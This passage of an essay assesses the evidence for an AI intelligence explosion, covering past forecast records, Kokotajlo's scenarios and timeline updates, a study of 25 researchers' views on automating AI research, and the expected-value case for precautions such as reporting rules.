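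The same people were too optimistic about machinery. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the total was 0.01 million. These errors are a reason for caution about extending AI's record in mathematics to factories and medicine.

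### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

The believers' best evidence is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of how AI might develop that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. *Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025) picked out 35 of its predictions for 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 right, 9 partly right or unclear, and 7 wrong. The grader spent only about an hour on it and relied mostly on intuition. Still, the score is impressive for a detailed story, because the probabilities of its details multiply, as they do for Nielsen's steps. If each of the 35 predictions had an independent 80% chance of being right, all of them would come true only about once in 2,500 tries.

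Kokotajlo discussed the rest of his predictions with the editor Clara Collier in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). Collier credited him with foreseeing that companies would let models run longer before answering and combine several models into teams, and that 2026 would be the year of the AI assistant. He underestimated how many people would regularly talk to chatbots by now, expecting hundreds of millions. The floods of AI propaganda and separate internets for different political camps that he predicted mostly didn't happen, and new chip factories came much later than he expected. Collier suggested that people who are bullish about AI underestimate how long physical work takes. Kokotajlo accepted the error about factories but not the general rule, pointing out that he had never forecast humanoid robots everywhere and that his scenario had no self-driving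 cars.

There is a selection effect here, because many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021 and readers remember the essay that came true. Kokotajlo's next attempt, *AI 2027*, is a fairer test because it was famous before anyone could check it. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to about 75%. The prediction that matters most for an intelligence explosion, AI's boost to AI research, was doing far worse. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the forecasters' own estimate, this boost had reached only 17% of the predicted level.

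Then METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from it that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as before, a speedup five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given under a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. By that they mean a system that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers.

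When something happens that a model gave only a 4% chance, a forecaster can keep the model and discard the predicted futures that no longer fit, or trust the model less. Lifland and colleagues did some of both. The remaining futures pointed to February 2027, but the team checked this date against simpler extrapolations, most of which gave later dates, and admitted that they couldn't confidently say why the model had failed. METR's figure may instead be too high, since METR itself would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3.

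These forecasters change their minds, which is a point against calling their belief faith. They moved their expected dates later during 2025 and then moved them earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. Dates that change this much this quickly give little reason for confidence in any particular year.

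### Forecasting AI and forecasting a runaway

Williams thinks the record on capabilities favours the believers over many of their critics, and he is right. But the record is weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion than it seems. Someone who expects runaway self-improvement would have predicted the Olympiad gold medal, and so would someone who expects fast progress that later levels off. If both views make an event equally likely, the event does not change the odds between them. The medal is strong evidence only against the claim that machines could never reason about mathematics.

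Kokotajlo's best predictions didn't depend on a feedback loop either. He told Collier that he had asked what the obvious next step was for the technology of 2021, and that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. His measure of how much AI boosts research does test the loop. It went from far behind schedule to ahead of schedule in a few months, largely because of one report with most of its best evidence redacted.

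The most accurate forecasters disagree about the long run. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how well people did on the 38 questions with known answers and how dangerous they thought AI or anything else would be by 2100. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts gave similar answers where clear past data existed, but disagreed about unprecedented events. More questions will be settled in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have said by then that human-level general AI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

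### What 25 researchers said

Interviews help to explain why well-informed people disagree, though they can't settle who is right. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to be interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and spoke to the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics.

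Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 raised doubts about explosive growth for technical reasons, such as a shortage of computing power or data. At least 11 people must therefore have both raised such doubts and ranked automated research among the most severe and urgent risks.

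Most researchers at the leading companies saw a fairly clear path to automating their own work, while academics more often saw major obstacles. People in the companies said they had seen objections to AI progress fail year after year. Sceptics answered that companies have investors to impress, and several people noted that committed believers are the ones who leave universities for the laboratories. In academia, a doctoral student said, anyone who raised such ideas might be "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Social pressure therefore favours opposite views in the two places, so a majority in either is weaker evidence than it looks.

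The sample can't show what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues found seven participants through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. People who find the topic silly were presumably less likely to agree to an hour-long interview. One author did the main analysis alone, with an AI model sorting some of the answers. The interviews took place before most of the acceleration that METR measured.

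### How much proof a precaution needs

The 11 or more researchers who doubted an explosion and still worried about automated research were not contradicting themselves. To believe that something will happen, you should think it more likely than not. To prepare for it, you need only think that the expected benefit of preparing is greater than the cost:

prepare if p × share of the damage prevented × damage > cost

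Suppose, with invented numbers, that an intelligence explosion would do 1,000 units of damage to an unprepared world. A rule that made laboratories report on their automated research might do 1 unit of harm and prevent a tenth of the damage, so it would be worth having if the probability of an explosion were above 1%. A long pause in AI development might do 100 units of harm and prevent half of the damage, so it would be worth having only if the probability were above 20%. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause or a substantial slowdown, so they have a heavier burden of proof than someone who asks for reports.

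In a discussion of *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, a critic attacked both halves of this reasoning. He saw no good reason to expect superintelligence soon, and he thought AI risk would be a poor target for intervention even if superintelligence were coming. The reply addressed the first point, arguing that it is more sensible to expect superintelligence in a decade of surprising AI progress, when a fair number of experts take the possibility seriously, than in a decade picked at random. That is another choice of comparison class, and a reasonable one, but it doesn't show that any particular precaution would work.

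The formula's well-known weakness is that if the damage is large enough, almost any probability justifies almost any cost. The strangers in robes could use it to ask for everything their listeners own. Precautions also compete with other good uses of money, and Thorstad says that belief in the singularity helped move charitable giving away from global health. He also considers windfall clauses, under which AI companies would promise to share extreme profits, to be important but less urgent the less likely an intelligence explosion is.

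Thorstad's suggestion to leave the work to later generations makes sense if the danger is distant and gives plenty of warning. It makes much less sense if convincing proof would arrive only a year or two beforehand, because governments can rarely write and enforce a new law that quickly.

Some precautions would be useful even without runaway self-improvement. Checking orders for synthetic DNA, for example, would make it harder to build a biological weapon with any capable AI. In a later talk, *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen argues that the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would give people, including easier ways to make dangerous technologies. He thinks many people have dismissed the risk because they find a rogue machine implausible.

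The researchers in the interview study disagreed about "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from governments or companies, but almost all favoured more transparency. Reporting rules impose a small enough burden to be worth having even if an intelligence explosion is unlikely. They would also give believers and sceptics some of the figures they now have to guess.
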